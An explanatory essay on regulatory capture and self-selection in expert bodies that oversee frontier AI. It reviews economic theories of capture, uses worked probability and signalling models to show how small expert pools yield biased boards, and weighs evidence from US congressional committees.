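# Regulatory capture and self-selection in expert oversight bodies for frontier AI

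## What capture means and which bodies oversee frontier AI

Regulatory capture is the process by which an interest group, usually an industry, turns the body that should supervise it to its own advantage. Political scientists and economists developed the idea from the 1950s onward by studying railways, trucking, airlines and broadcasting. It is now relevant to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the few companies that build them. Agencies, advisory panels, auditors and industry standards bodies, among others, assess these companies or advise those who do. All of these bodies need specialists, and each recruits from a small pool of people qualified to serve on it, whether or not they apply. Many people in the pool have worked for the companies under review, receive money from them or hope to join them. Those who seek or accept a seat may also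 differ from the rest of the pool, an effect called self-selection. A body could therefore come to favour one side without anyone taking a bribe or breaking a rule.

### Definitions of capture

The modern theory begins with the economist George Stigler, whose 1971 article "The Theory of Economic Regulation" treats regulation as a good that firms buy from politicians. Carrigan and Coglianese set out his reasoning in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Only the state has the power to coerce, and firms want it to use that power for them through subsidies, limits on new competitors, rules on substitute or complementary products, or fixed prices. They tend to prefer entry limits to subsidies, because newcomers would claim a share of any subsidy. Voters far outnumber firms, but a single rule costs each voter too little to make it worth studying, while a firm with a large stake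 will pay for campaigns and find jobs for party members. Stigler concluded that industries generally acquire regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. He never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, though later writers attached it to him.

His evidence was thin. He found that American states with longer rail hauls allowed heavier trucks in the 1930s, and took this to mean that railways used the law against truckers on the short routes where the two competed. But long hauls may also be more common in thinly populated states, where heavy trucks endanger fewer people, so the correlation is also consistent with legislatures serving the public.

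Later economists softened the thesis. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist, describes an observation by Sam Peltzman, who had put Stigler's theory into mathematical form, that even rules with real health or safety benefits can hurt competition. For example, large drug companies can bear the cost of proving a drug safe and effective far more easily than small innovators can. A costly safety test for AI models would presumably favour the largest developers in the same way, even if its drafters thought only of the public. So a rule's benefit to an industry, or to part of it, is poor evidence of capture.

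Dal Bó's *Regulatory Capture* (2006) reviews the theory and evidence on capture and distinguishes a narrow sense of the term from a broad one. In the narrow sense, which *Regulation and Regulatory Capture* adopts from Dal Bó, regulated firms manipulate the authorities that are supposed to supervise them. In the broad sense, any special interest influences any act of the state, including taxes and legislation. Most of the bodies that examine frontier models could not be captured in the narrow sense, because they are not regulators and some are not even public. The broad sense includes them, but it also makes almost any successful lobbying look like capture.

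*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) defines capture as a shift in regulation that benefits the regulated industry at the public's expense, occurs "consistently or repeatedly", and results from the industry's own "intent and action". Neither a single bad decision nor a motive alone is enough to meet this definition. Carpenter and Moss accept that requiring intent will miss some real cases, because they think false diagnoses are currently far more common. They also allow that other interests, such as unions or activists, can capture a regulator. With that extension, capture is a lasting shift in a body's decisions away from the public interest and toward a narrow interest, brought about by that interest.

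The definition of capture affects what counts as evidence of it. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon afterwards became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator. He wrote that the older the commission got, the more it would take the railways' view. Scholars have quoted his letter ever since as proof that the commission was captured. Carpenter and Moss reply that the letter records an interested observer's prediction and contains no evidence of what the commissioners later did.

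Carpenter and Moss also separate weak from strong capture. Suppose having no regulation is worth zero to the public, regulation free of capture is worth *U*, and the regulation that actually exists is worth *C*. Capture is weak if 0 < *C* < *U*, because the public loses something but is still better off than with no regulation. It is strong if *C* < 0, in which case abolishing or entirely replacing the regulation would serve the public better. If a testing institute would find eight in ten dangerous flaws but pressure from companies cuts this to five, capture is weak and the remedy is to repair the institute. If instead the institute's approval leads hospitals and ministries to rely on models that nobody has properly examined, the public might be safer without it. The scale measures public benefit rather than motive, so an agency whose officials thought only of industry's interests would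 still count as weakly captured if the public gained something from it.

Stigler worried about too much regulation that keeps competitors out. Carpenter and Moss add "corrosive capture", in which firms get rules or enforcement weaker than the legislature intended or than the public interest would recommend. AI specialists seem to fear this more. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024, and approached nobody then affiliated with a developer of general-purpose models. Most interviewees were concerned that rules would be too weak or absent. Most did not believe that American AI policy was captured at the time, although many disliked the amount of industry influence. They also named 14 different public-interest goals for AI regulation, and only the prevention of harm came up in nearly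 every interview (15 of 17). This disagreement about what the public interest is makes capture hard to diagnose, because it is hard to measure a shift away from it.

### What can pass for capture

A regulator may side with a company without being captured, because the company is right or because its arguments are good enough to convince an honest person. The legal scholar James Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, recalls that the hard part of his work was telling cultural capture from "plain old ideology". In his main example, a Californian named Barbara Smiley sued Citibank in 1992 over late fees on her credit card. During the case, the bank's federal regulator proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest, so only the law of South Dakota, where Citibank had placed its card business, would apply. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator and the bank won. Kwak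 (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, concedes that an official could sincerely believe that freeing banks from fifty different sets of fee rules would make credit cheaper. The outcome alone doesn't show whether the regulator was captured. It would help to know whether the officials sought out the opposing case and whether they changed their minds when the facts turned against them.

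An institute that lacks the money and staff to test a model thoroughly will tend to let it pass, which from outside also looks like favouritism. Wei and colleagues firmly exclude policy failures without corporate involvement from their definition of capture. But *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, Von Knebel's policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, argues that understaffed regulators rely on the companies they regulate for information and even for personnel. Companies can then overwhelm regulators with complex material or show them only a selection. A lack of resources therefore makes capture easier, and it becomes capture if companies exploit it or lobby to keep the budget small.

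The third case is a law that was lenient from the start. Officials who faithfully apply a weak statute have not shifted toward the industry. The industry may have captured the legislature earlier, which Carpenter and Moss also count as capture, but changing the oversight body's membership would not fix that. Kwak's chapter describes a contrasting case. The scope of Congress's 1994 law against abusive mortgages depended on the type of loan, yet the Federal Reserve chose not to examine lenders that were not banks. This looks like a shift because the law was stricter than the Fed's practice. Bodies that test AI models under voluntary agreements often have no such text to measure their conduct against, which makes corrosion harder to see.

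### Who does the capturing, and through what ties

Three parties have both the motive and the means to capture an expert body. The first is industry, though its companies rarely act together. There are only a few frontier companies, so a rule that burdens one may help another, and a reviewer who owns shares in one has a reason to judge its competitors harshly.

The second possible captor is the government that appoints the members. An elected government is entitled to change policy and to overrule its experts openly. Capture begins when ministers use appointments, budgets or secrecy to change what the experts report. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, Council on Foreign Relations, July 2026) describes a form of this capture specific to AI. Tests of frontier models will produce findings that are themselves national security assets, and a body that handles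 those findings badly could become a subsidiary of the intelligence agencies.

The third is a funder or a school of thought, such as a foundation that pays for much of the research in a small field, or a circle of people who share one view of what the danger is. Kwak notes that observers often cite the US Environmental Protection Agency as free of capture by industry, while some American critics call it captive to environmental groups. He also reports the view that people who apply to work there probably already hold strong opinions about the environment. If that explains the agency's outlook, it could have arisen without any action by environmental groups, and it should be called bias rather than capture. Likewise, an AI panel that leans one way only because one sort of person applied is biased, and it becomes captured once an interest arranges that lean or works to preserve it.

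Influence usually comes through a tie, which is a link between a member and an interested party. The most familiar ties are past, present or hoped-for jobs, and the movement of people between regulator and industry, in either direction, is called the revolving door. Contracts, research grants, shareholdings and close personal relations are also ties. Someone who has consulted for every frontier developer may favour the industry as a whole but has little reason to favour one firm. An exclusive tie, meaning one to the company under review and to none of its competitors, gives a member a clearer motive to favour that company.

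Some influence needs no payment at all. Kwak gives the name "cultural capture" to influence that works through shared, unspoken assumptions, and describes three channels for it:

- Identity: regulators trust people whom they see as members of their own group. Swiss officer trainees, for instance, trusted members of their own platoon more than others, although chance had decided who belonged to which.
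- Status: regulators defer to people with more money, prestige or apparent brilliance. In one experiment players offered more money to "stars" of a trivia quiz, even though the researchers had in effect handed out the title at random.
- Relationships: regulators listen to people they meet socially and will have to face again.

One of his anecdotes gives a sense of it. In 2010, a team setting up a new consumer protection agency visited a large bank. An executive mistook an employee of the bank's existing regulator for one of the visitors and introduced himself. The employee replied, "No, I'm one of you."

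The experiments show that such effects exist among students and trainees who play for modest sums, but not how large the effects are when an official decides on a bank or an AI model. Kwak concedes that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that culture determined the outcome. Carpenter and Moss would call such influence capture only where firms had deliberately shaped the climate of opinion. Experts named status as a channel of influence on AI policy in 7 of the 17 interviews by Wei and colleagues. They more often mentioned agenda-setting (15) and the capture of academics, who in turn advise policymakers (10).

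### Four types of body

The bodies that examine frontier AI, or may soon do so, fall into four types. They differ in who picks the members and how much the members can decide.

| Type | Example | Who appoints | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public advisory panel | The European Union's scientific panel on general-purpose AI | The European Commission | Its advice and formal warnings; orders and fines remain with the Commission |
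| Government testing institute | The UK's AI Security Institute | The government, as employer | What to test, where the company agrees, and what to publish; it cannot block a release |
| Private auditor or verifier | METR, an American non-profit that measures what AI systems can do | Its own board and managers | Its methods and conclusions; the company decides on release |
| Industry standards body | The body that Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026 | Still open; in the financial body it copies, public governors must outnumber industry's | Tests up to 30 days before release, voluntary at first and later a condition of deployment in the US |

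Members of the first three types of body produce findings and advice that others act on. Capture there would mostly be corrosive, showing up as narrower tests and softer wording. Von Knebel cites an earlier European panel, the High-Level Expert Group on AI, whose 52 members included four ethicists. The group dropped its proposed red lines on autonomous weapons and the surveillance of citizens, and one participant complained of "extreme industrial weight". This suggests industry influence, but the number of ethicists doesn't show how many members came from industry, and the complaint comes from one side of the dispute. If a body could keep models off the market, companies could still try to weaken its tests, but the largest could also try to make the tests too expensive for newcomers to pass, which is the older danger that Stigler described.

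### Why the pool is small

Few people have trained or tested a frontier model, because few organisations can afford to build one. Most of those people work for the companies that build the models. Von Knebel writes that almost all the expertise needed to govern the technology is inside the companies that would be regulated, and that regulators struggle to compete with private-sector pay when hiring specialists. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in their Council on Foreign Relations article, likewise expect that the scarcest resource of any new body will be people who can test frontier capabilities in a scientifically valid way. This knowledge also goes out of date, since someone who left a frontier company three years ago understands models that the company has since replaced several times.

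Universities and non-profits could in principle train their own specialists. They can study openly released models, but they need the developer's permission to examine an unreleased one. According to Nguyen and her co-authors, companies grant this access at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and one release at a time. An outside evaluator who has never taken a salary from a company may still depend on it for access to the next model, and so for the experience that makes an evaluator worth appointing. This creates an incentive to be agreeable, though whether it changes verdicts is an empirical question.

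Rules against conflicts of interest shrink the pool further. A ban on former employees removes many of the people who know the systems best, and a ban on company grants would also remove some academics. Von Knebel points out that cooling-off periods, the required wait before moving between regulator and regulated company, limit later careers and may put off good candidates. Those making appointments must then choose between the few candidates with ties to the companies and the few who know less about the models.

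## Models of how a small pool of experts becomes a biased board

Formal models show how much bias a given way of filling a board would produce and what an observer would see if it were at work, but they cannot establish that any real board is biased. Economists and political scientists built most of them for legislatures, utilities and universities, though they apply to any body that depends on a few specialists.

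### Self-selection

Suppose that 200 people are qualified to serve on a board that reviews frontier models, and that 120 of them (60%) have a tie to a frontier company. A ministry fills nine seats by lottery from the whole pool. The chance that tied experts hold at least five seats follows from the binomial formula:

P(majority) = Σ C(9, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(9 − *k*), summed over *k* = 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9

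Here *p* is the share of experts in the lottery pool who have ties, *k* is the number of them who win a seat, and C(9, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* seats out of nine. With *p* = 0.6, the five terms are 0.251, 0.251, 0.161, 0.060 and 0.010, and their sum is about 0.73. So even a fair lottery would probably produce a majority of experts with ties, because most of the pool has them.

Now suppose that experts must apply, and that half of the tied experts do so but only a fifth of the others. The ministry receives 60 applications from tied experts and 16 from the rest, so *p* rises to 60/76, or 0.79. The terms become 0.076, 0.190, 0.305, 0.286 and 0.119. Even though the ministry chooses fairly among the applicants, the chance of a tied majority rises to about 0.98, and the chance that tied experts hold seven or more seats rises from 0.23 to 0.71.

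The two application rates affect *p* only through their ratio. The pool holds 1.5 tied experts for every untied one, and tied experts apply 2.5 times as often, so there are 3.75 tied applicants for every untied one. Rates of 25% and 10% would give the same *p*.

The binomial formula treats each seat as a separate draw with the same odds, although nobody can fill two seats. Correcting for this changes 0.73 to 0.74 and leaves 0.98 as it is. More seriously, the calculation assumes that the ministry ignores both merit and ties when it picks among applicants, which few ministries would do. It also counts all ties alike, so five members with ties to five competing companies count as a tied majority even though they may agree on very little.

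Tied experts might apply more often partly because taking part is costly. *Meetings with costly participation* (Osborne, Rosenthal and Turner, 2000) models a meeting that anyone may attend at some cost, where the decision is a compromise among those who come. In equilibrium, few people attend, and those who do hold extreme positions. Roughly, people who expect to be content with the compromise have little reason to attend. *Meetings with Costly Participation* (Turner and Weninger, 2005) tests the idea on the clam fishery off the American mid-Atlantic coast. Firms that preferred extreme policies were much more likely to attend the public meetings that set the rules, as were firms that were larger, more influential or nearer to the meetings.

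This doesn't by itself predict a board that leans toward industry, since extreme opponents of the companies have the same reason to attend. The board would lean one way only if serving were easier for one side or mattered more to it. A company would make serving easier for its employees if it kept paying them while they were on the board, whereas an academic might have to give up research time.

The ministry could draft members from the whole pool, which would bring the probability back to 0.73. *Optimal committee design and political participation*, a paper in the Journal of Theoretical Politics, contains a separate argument for drafting. Too few people volunteer because the information they bring benefits everyone, so drafting can leave the whole community better off. That model assumes all members want the same outcome, so it deals with too little information rather than with bias. Alternatively,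 the ministry could keep voluntary applications and give each untied applicant 2.5 times a tied applicant's chance of selection. It could even fill all nine seats from the 16 untied applicants, but with 16 people to choose from instead of 76, it might have to accept less skill.

### Co-optation

Appointment by lottery has no memory, but co-optation, the choice of new members by existing ones, lets a board's past composition influence its future. Take a pool in which 50% of experts have ties and a board that starts at 80%. A third of the seats turn over each term. Of the new members, 60% resemble the existing board and the remaining 40% resemble the pool. If *s* is the tied share of the board, the share after one term is:

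*s*′ = (2/3) × *s* + (1/3) × (0.6 × *s* + 0.4 × 0.5)

Under co-optation, the tied share falls from 80% to 76%, 72.5%, 69.5%, 66.9% and about 65% over five terms. If all new members came from the pool instead, it would fall to about 54%. Each term closes 13% of the remaining gap between board and pool under co-optation, compared with 33% without it, so the gap takes nearly five terms to halve rather than fewer than two. With three-year terms, halving the gap under co-optation takes about 15 years.

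Co-optation of this kind delays the return to the pool's average but does not prevent it, because 40% of new members still come from outside the board's circle. Two other rules would prevent it. If every new member resembled the board, the share of tied members would stay at 80%. It would also stay at 80% if the majority gave every co-opted seat to tied candidates, because all of the 60% of new members it chose would be tied, as would half of the other 40% (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8). Under this second rule, a board that began with a 55% tied majority would climb to 77% after five terms and continue toward 80%. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether the minority gets a say in proportion to its size or the majority decides every co-opted seat.

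Moisson and Tirole (2026), in *Meritocracy and Homophily in Collegial Organizations*, model incumbents who value talent but also prefer people like themselves, and who think ahead about future votes. In the voting strategies they analyse in the online appendix, the majority backs its own candidate whenever that person is at least as talented as the rival. It accepts a more talented rival, except possibly when the majority is at its smallest and one more defeat could cost it control. A board with a comfortable majority could thus recruit on merit for years and begin to favour its own side only when its control was at risk, so an observer who checked only the earlier years would miss the bias.

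In Moisson and Tirole (2020), *Organizational Spirals and Spontaneous Affirmative Action*, small differences in an organisation's initial quality or diversity can start a virtuous or vicious spiral. The organisation voluntarily favours minority candidates only when its mix of quality and diversity is unattractive but can still be fixed, so a board that is content with its membership has no reason to do so.

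Self-selection and co-optation can also work together. If the outside seats are filled from applicants rather than the whole pool, the board drifts toward the average applicant. When half the pool is tied, and 50% of tied experts apply but only 20% of untied experts do, 71% of applicants are tied. Even a board that gave up co-optation completely would therefore settle well above 50% tied. Neither process requires any company to act, so the result by itself is bias rather than capture.

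### How much a biased expert can convey

A board full of experts with industry ties may still be useful if the people it advises can learn something from it. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) introduced the standard model of this problem, in which a better-informed sender sends a message to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2024), Thomas Schelling had noted in 1960 that talk works differently between allies and between opponents, and the model came from thinking about the cases in between.

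The simplest version is the uniform-quadratic case. An AI model's true safety is a number between 0 (very dangerous) and 1 (harmless), with every value equally likely. Only the expert knows this number. The ministry wants its level of trust to match the number, while the expert wants trust that is higher by an amount *b*, the bias. Each side's loss is proportional to the square of the gap between the actual level of trust and the level it wants. The ministry knows *b*, but it can't check what the expert tells it.

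The expert cannot credibly report an exact number in this setting. If the ministry believed the number, the expert would add *b* to it. The ministry would expect this and subtract *b*, so the expert would add more, and so on. The expert can still truthfully report which of several intervals contains the number, as long as falsely claiming the next interval up would raise the ministry's trust higher than even the expert wants.

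The ministry responds to each message by choosing the midpoint of the interval. When the true number lies on a boundary, the expert must be indifferent between the midpoints on either side, so each interval must be 4*b* longer than the one below it. If the lowest interval has length *x*, then the *N* intervals total *Nx* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*, which must equal 1. Since *x* must be positive, the expert can convey *N* distinct messages only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is below 1.

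| Bias *b* | Distinct messages | Intervals | Reduction in the ministry's expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0 to 0.13; 0.13 to 0.47; 0.47 to 1 | 81% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0 to 0.1; 0.1 to 1 | 27% |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0 to 1 | None |

At *b* = 0.05, three messages give 0.6, which is below 1, but four would give 1.2, so the expert can use at most three. At *b* = 0.25, even two messages give exactly 1, so the expert can convey nothing. These are the most informative equilibria. Less informative ones also exist, including one in which the ministry ignores the expert. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found incorrect statements in the original proof that such interval equilibria exist, but confirmed the theorem with a correct proof.

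The intervals are short at the dangerous end and long at the safe end. When an expert who wants the ministry to trust the company reports danger, the report is informative because it goes against the expert's own wishes. The ministry learns very little from "It is safe", which covers nine tenths of the scale at *b* = 0.2.

The numbers also give a rough comparison of knowledge and independence. Advice from an unbiased outsider who can tell only whether a model belongs in the safer or the more dangerous half would cut the ministry's expected squared error by 75%. That is much better than the advice of a perfectly informed expert with a bias of 0.2, and only slightly worse than that of one with a bias of 0.05. So the ministry should accept a mild bias in exchange for real expertise, but not a strong one. However, nobody knows how to measure *b* for a real board member.

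When the ministry knows *b*, it discounts the advice correctly, and its decisions are right on average though imprecise. If the expert concealed the tie and the ministry took every report at face value, its trust would be too high by *b* each time. Disclosure therefore replaces a bias with a loss of information, which is an improvement but still leaves the tied expert less useful than an untied one with the same knowledge.

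In the model, the expert is already informed, and the results change if acquiring information takes effort. In Pei (2015), *Communication with endogenous information acquisition*, the sender first decides how much information to gather and then always passes on all of it. The expert has no reason to gather details that the receiver would not believe. An expert with an upward bias can also be more precise when recommending a larger action, the reverse of the pattern in Crawford and Sobel. A vague safety report could thus come from an expert who is withholding information or from one who never looked closely, and inspecting the test records might show which.

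### Why a parent body may still want specialists

Gilligan and Krehbiel (1987) used this model in *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees* to explain why the majority in the US House of Representatives accepted a limit on its own power. In the late nineteenth century, the House increasingly stopped its members from amending bills that its committees had drafted, even though the majority could have refused these restrictions.

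Gilligan and Krehbiel argue that the parent body got better information in return. In their model, a committee can pay a cost *k* to learn exactly what a policy will do. Under an open rule, the parent body may then amend the committee's proposal freely. The parent body gets the outcome it wants on average, but the committee reports only a range for the policy's effect, not the exact value. The committee also bears the whole cost of study while both sides benefit equally, so it often decides not to study the policy even when the combined benefit would exceed the cost. In one example, an agriculture committee wants high farm incomes. When it proposes large subsidies, the parent body suspects exaggeration and can infer little about what farmers earn without them.

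Under a closed rule, the parent body can only accept the proposal or keep the status quo. The average outcome moves to the committee's preferred point, which hurts the parent body, but the committee has more reason to study and its proposals reveal more. If the committee's bias is 0.1 on the same scale as before, the parent body's expected squared error is about 0.083 with no information, 0.031 with an informed committee under an open rule, and 0.015 under a closed rule. Giving up the right to amend therefore halves the parent body's expected loss compared with the open rule. By the model's formulas, this advantage disappears at a bias of about 0.16 if the committee would have studied the matter anyway. With a somewhat stronger bias, a closed rule is worthwhile only if the committee would otherwise not study the matter, and with a very strong bias it is never worthwhile.

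The European Commission's scientific panel on general-purpose AI works under a nearly open rule, since the Commission decides what to do with its advice. A standards body whose approval was required for deployment would be closer to a closed rule. It would have a stronger incentive to examine models thoroughly, but its preferences would also have more influence, so the composition of its board would matter more.

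A parent body would therefore like its specialists to share its views and to have low costs of study. For frontier AI these two aims probably conflict, because recent work at a frontier company lowers the cost of study, *k*, but may raise the bias, *b*. Under the theory, the lower *k* is a legitimate reason to appoint someone with that background, but the appointment alone doesn't show whether it was the actual reason.

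### Officials who can hide what they know

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the expert can claim anything. Test results are often different, because an institute that has found a dangerous flaw can demonstrate it, though it can also keep quiet. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1991) builds a theory of capture on this ability to withhold evidence.

Their model has a regulated company, an agency that supervises it and a legislature called Congress. The company is either efficient or inefficient, and it knows which. The agency sometimes finds proof of the company's type and sometimes finds nothing. It cannot invent proof, but it can hide what it found and claim that the search failed. Congress can't tell a failed search from a hidden result. An efficient company can pass as inefficient and collect extra profit if Congress doesn't know its type, so it would pay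 the agency to hide proof that it is efficient. An inefficient company has nothing to gain from hiding proof of its type.

Congress can prevent the deal by rewarding the agency for reporting. The reward must be at least the company's gain from silence divided by (1 + λ), where 1 + λ is what the company spends to give the agency one unit of benefit. If silence is worth $10 million to the company, and it must spend $5 to give the agency a benefit the agency values at $1, a reward of $2 million is enough. Ethics laws that make favours riskier raise λ and so lower the necessary reward.

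Congress can also reduce what the company stands to gain. In the model, it gives an apparently inefficient company a contract that comes closer to reimbursing its costs, which leaves less profit for an efficient company that pretends to be inefficient. But companies then try less hard to save money. A similar approach could work for AI models. If a bad test result delayed a release by a month rather than blocking it, a company would have less reason to press for silence, though the public would also have less protection.

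In the 1988 working paper behind the article, Laffont and Tirole list what companies can offer officials. Cash bribes are uncommon. The hope of a future job is much more common, and personal relationships also matter. Companies can also avoid criticising an agency in public, which suits officials who want a quiet life, or help the elected politicians who have influence over it. In the main version of the model, no bribes occur because Congress designs the rules so that no deal is worth making, but this requires rewards and weaker contracts. Finding no favours is therefore weak evidence that the threat of capture is unimportant.

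Laffont and Tirole also depart from Stigler's idea that regulation goes to whoever values it most. In their model, an agency's power consists of hiding information from Congress, so groups that benefit from Congress's ignorance have an advantage over groups that benefit when it is informed. Two groups with different aims can help each other. Environmentalists who want less pollution from a factory may prefer that Congress not learn how cheaply the factory could produce, because ignorance keeps output low, and the company prefers the same ignorance because it keeps profits high. If production is essential, stronger environmentalists raise the company's profits, but if Congress can shut an inefficient factory, they may lower them.

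How far Laffont and Tirole's model applies to AI depends on the kind of evidence. A demonstration that a model helps with a cyberattack is hard to dispute. A finding of "no dangerous capability" is weaker because the testers may have lacked time or skill, so their failure to report a danger is easy to excuse. Laffont and Tirole also assume that Congress wants only the public good, which they call an oversimplification. A government that wanted its national companies to win might not reward an institute for reporting bad news about them.

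### The prospect of an industry job

If companies usually reward officials with the prospect of a job, that prospect probably makes officials lenient. Brezis and Weiss (1997) describe a well-paid job after public service as an implicit bribe, which a company offers when the profit from lax regulation exceeds the cost. In their account, raising public salaries does not help, because officials receive the salary whatever they decide. The reward in Laffont and Tirole's model would work differently, because it depends on the official's report.

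Che (1995), in *Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion*, showed that the same prospect can make officials work harder. He identified three ways in which this could happen:

- Officials who study an industry to become employable in it also learn things that make them better regulators.
- Companies can't directly observe an official's ability, so officials may regulate more aggressively to display it.
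- An official who hopes to make a private deal with a company must first find something worth hiding, and so monitors more closely. Since such deals sometimes fail, part of what the official discovers reaches the government anyway.

The third effect is an odd defence of corruption, and it helps the public only if enough deals fail. The other two are more relevant to AI. A tester at a government institute who finds a serious flaw in a frontier model has shown the skill that frontier companies pay for. The prospect of a job at one of these companies therefore encourages testers to make impressive technical discoveries, but it gives them little reason to do dull work, such as checking whether a company kept its earlier promises, and no reason to recommend that a future employer delay a release.

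Che's argument also depends on what companies look for when they hire officials. If they hire for ability, officials will try to look able. If they hire to reward past favours, or make it known that they won't hire strict officials, officials have more to gain from being lenient. Both kinds of hiring can occur in the same industry at once.

Salant (1995), in *Behind the Revolving Door*, also concluded that the revolving door can be beneficial, but for a different reason. If company managers and regulators serve short terms that end together, neither side can trust the other for long, and companies have little incentive to invest. Staggered terms and later industry jobs for regulators can lengthen the relationship and improve performance. Salant studied public utilities. Regulators of frontier AI may care less about encouraging investment, so this benefit probably applies less to them than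 the one Che describes.

Banning regulators from industry jobs would remove the good incentives along with the bad ones. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, accept that closing the revolving door can solve capture, but warn that companies would lose useful expertise and that officials might demand higher pay. They prefer a conditional restriction, under which skilled regulators do not necessarily lose good careers.

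### Predictions that conflict

The models disagree about what a researcher should find in real records.

| What to observe | If bias dominates | If information or effort dominates |
|---|---|---|
| Views on a specialised committee compared with its parent body | Far apart, because people with a stake select themselves | Close together, because the parent body wants reports it can believe |
| Decisions by members with ties | More favourable to the company than decisions by untied members on the same evidence | No more favourable, or more accurate in hindsight |
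| Officials who later join the industry | More lenient than colleagues before they leave | As strict as colleagues or stricter |
| Effect of a ban on industry jobs | Stricter supervision | Less effort and weaker applicants |
| Effect of rewarding officials for reported flaws | More reports, especially where companies had most to lose from them | Little change, because officials already reported what they found |

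Studies of Congress are relevant to the first row of the table, and career records to the third. The comparisons are harder to interpret than they appear in the table, because opposite effects can cancel out. If half of the officials who leave for industry were lenient to please a future employer and the other half were strict to impress one, on average they would look no different from their colleagues, even though the prospect of a job had changed how each of them acted.

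## Whether legislators select themselves onto committees

Since the 1970s, political scientists have argued about whether members of US congressional committees are preference outliers, meaning that their views differ from the whole chamber's by more than chance would produce. Congress records who sits on each committee and how every member votes, and researchers have also obtained lists of the seats members requested. If self-selection skews committee membership, it should be easier to detect in Congress than almost anywhere else.

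### Requests for seats

New members of the House of Representatives tell their party which committees they would like to join, and party leaders try to fit these requests to the vacancies. Kenneth Shepsle analysed the requests of House Democrats in his 1978 book *The Giant Jigsaw Puzzle*. *The Industrial Organization of Congress* (Weingast and Marshall, 1988) reproduces his figures for six Congresses between 1961 and 1975. Of 193 new members, 58.5% got their first choice, 24.3% got another committee they had asked for, and 17.2% got nothing on their list. Members got their first choice 94.4% of the time when that committee had fewer requests than vacancies, but 30.5% of the time when it had more than two requests per vacancy.

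Members don't all ask for the most powerful committees, because those who aim too high may end up on one that nobody wants, such as Post Office. Three quarters of new members listed three or fewer of the about 25 committees. Shepsle could partly predict their requests from the number of farm workers, military employees or housing units in their districts. He also found that members were less likely to request a seat when it had more competitors.

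The requests are good evidence of self-selection, but some members who wanted a seat never asked because they expected not to get it. The same could happen with an expert board. If independent researchers believe that a ministry prefers candidates from industry, few of them will apply, and the ministry could then truthfully report that it had few independent candidates to choose from.

### Committees as a way of trading influence

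Weingast and Marshall explain why a chamber might accept committees full of interested members. Almost every interest is a minority in Congress, so its representatives must trade support with others. Suppose one group of members wants dams and another wants a regulatory agency that will benefit its voters. Each votes for the other's bill. Once the dams are built, the first group can join a new majority to abolish the agency. A promise not to do so is hard to enforce, because bills change between votes and a member can claim that voters at home no longer accept the deal.

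In Weingast and Marshall's idealised model, committees protect bargains between legislators. Only the committee responsible for a subject can bring a bill on it to a vote, and members keep their committee seats as long as they win re-election. If an agency's supporters control the relevant committee, they can block a bill to abolish the agency even when most of the chamber would vote for it. Members therefore give up influence over other subjects in exchange for control over the one that matters most to their voters. But a majority of the chamber must still approve whatever the committee proposes.

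If this is right, committee members should be preference outliers, and their districts should receive more than their share of benefits. Weingast and Marshall cite several studies that found such benefits. In 1970, applications for water and sewage grants succeeded 31% of the time in districts represented on the relevant appropriations subcommittee, compared with 18% in districts with no seat on either of the relevant committees. Under the model cities programme, which funded urban renewal, six of seven applications from the subcommittee's districts succeeded, compared with 38 of 116 from unrepresented districts. Faith, Leavens and Tollison (1982) found that the Federal Trade Commission brought disproportionately few antitrust suits against firms in districts represented on the subcommittees that oversaw it.

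None of these comparisons fully separates the effect of a seat from the reason a member wanted it. Failing sewers give a city a strong case for a grant and its representative a strong reason to join the committee. Evidence on defence spending was also mixed. One study found that members of the Armed Services committees obtained a larger share, but an earlier one did not.

A change in the rules gives somewhat better evidence. In the 1950s and early 1960s, the fiscal conservatives who dominated the House Appropriations Committee could place members on subcommittees whose subjects they had no stake in. By the mid-1960s this practice had ended, and members with a large stake took many of the seats. John Ferejohn found that appropriations by the Public Works Subcommittee then rose significantly. This is what one would expect if excluding interested members had held spending down, though the new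 members may not explain the whole increase, because federal spending was growing in other areas too.

### Comparing members' ratings

Researchers used interest groups' ratings of members of Congress to test whether committee members also held unusual views. A group typically picks 10 to 30 votes on issues it cares about and calculates the percentage on which each member voted its way (Poole 1981). Weingast and Marshall compared such ratings for committee members and the rest of the House in 1978. On a scale published by the American Security Council, which favoured a strong defence, members of the Armed Services Committee averaged 76.8 and other members 59.1. Several other committees and subcommittees also differed from the House, and Weingast and Marshall reported that every difference was statistically significant.

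Their test statistics are unreliable, and later attempts to reproduce them failed. A *t*-statistic is the gap between two averages divided by the error expected from chance, and researchers usually take a value above about 2 as evidence of a real difference. For Armed Services, the published gap of 17.7 points and *t* of 17.87 imply an expected error of about one point. For a committee of 38 members, that would mean a standard deviation of only six points on a scale from 0 to 100. The figures for environmental subcommittees imply a standard deviation of about 30, which is much more plausible.

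With a standard deviation of 30, the gap would still be significant for Armed Services (*t* of about 3.6), International Relations (about 2.3) and the environmental subcommittees, whose published *t* was 2.08. But *t* would fall from 9.57 to about 1.7 for the eight-member consumer protection subcommittee, and from 3.33 to about 0.6 for a four-member subcommittee on economic opportunity. These corrections are rough, because different groups' ratings have different spreads, but they reduce the table's many outliers to one clear case and two borderline ones.

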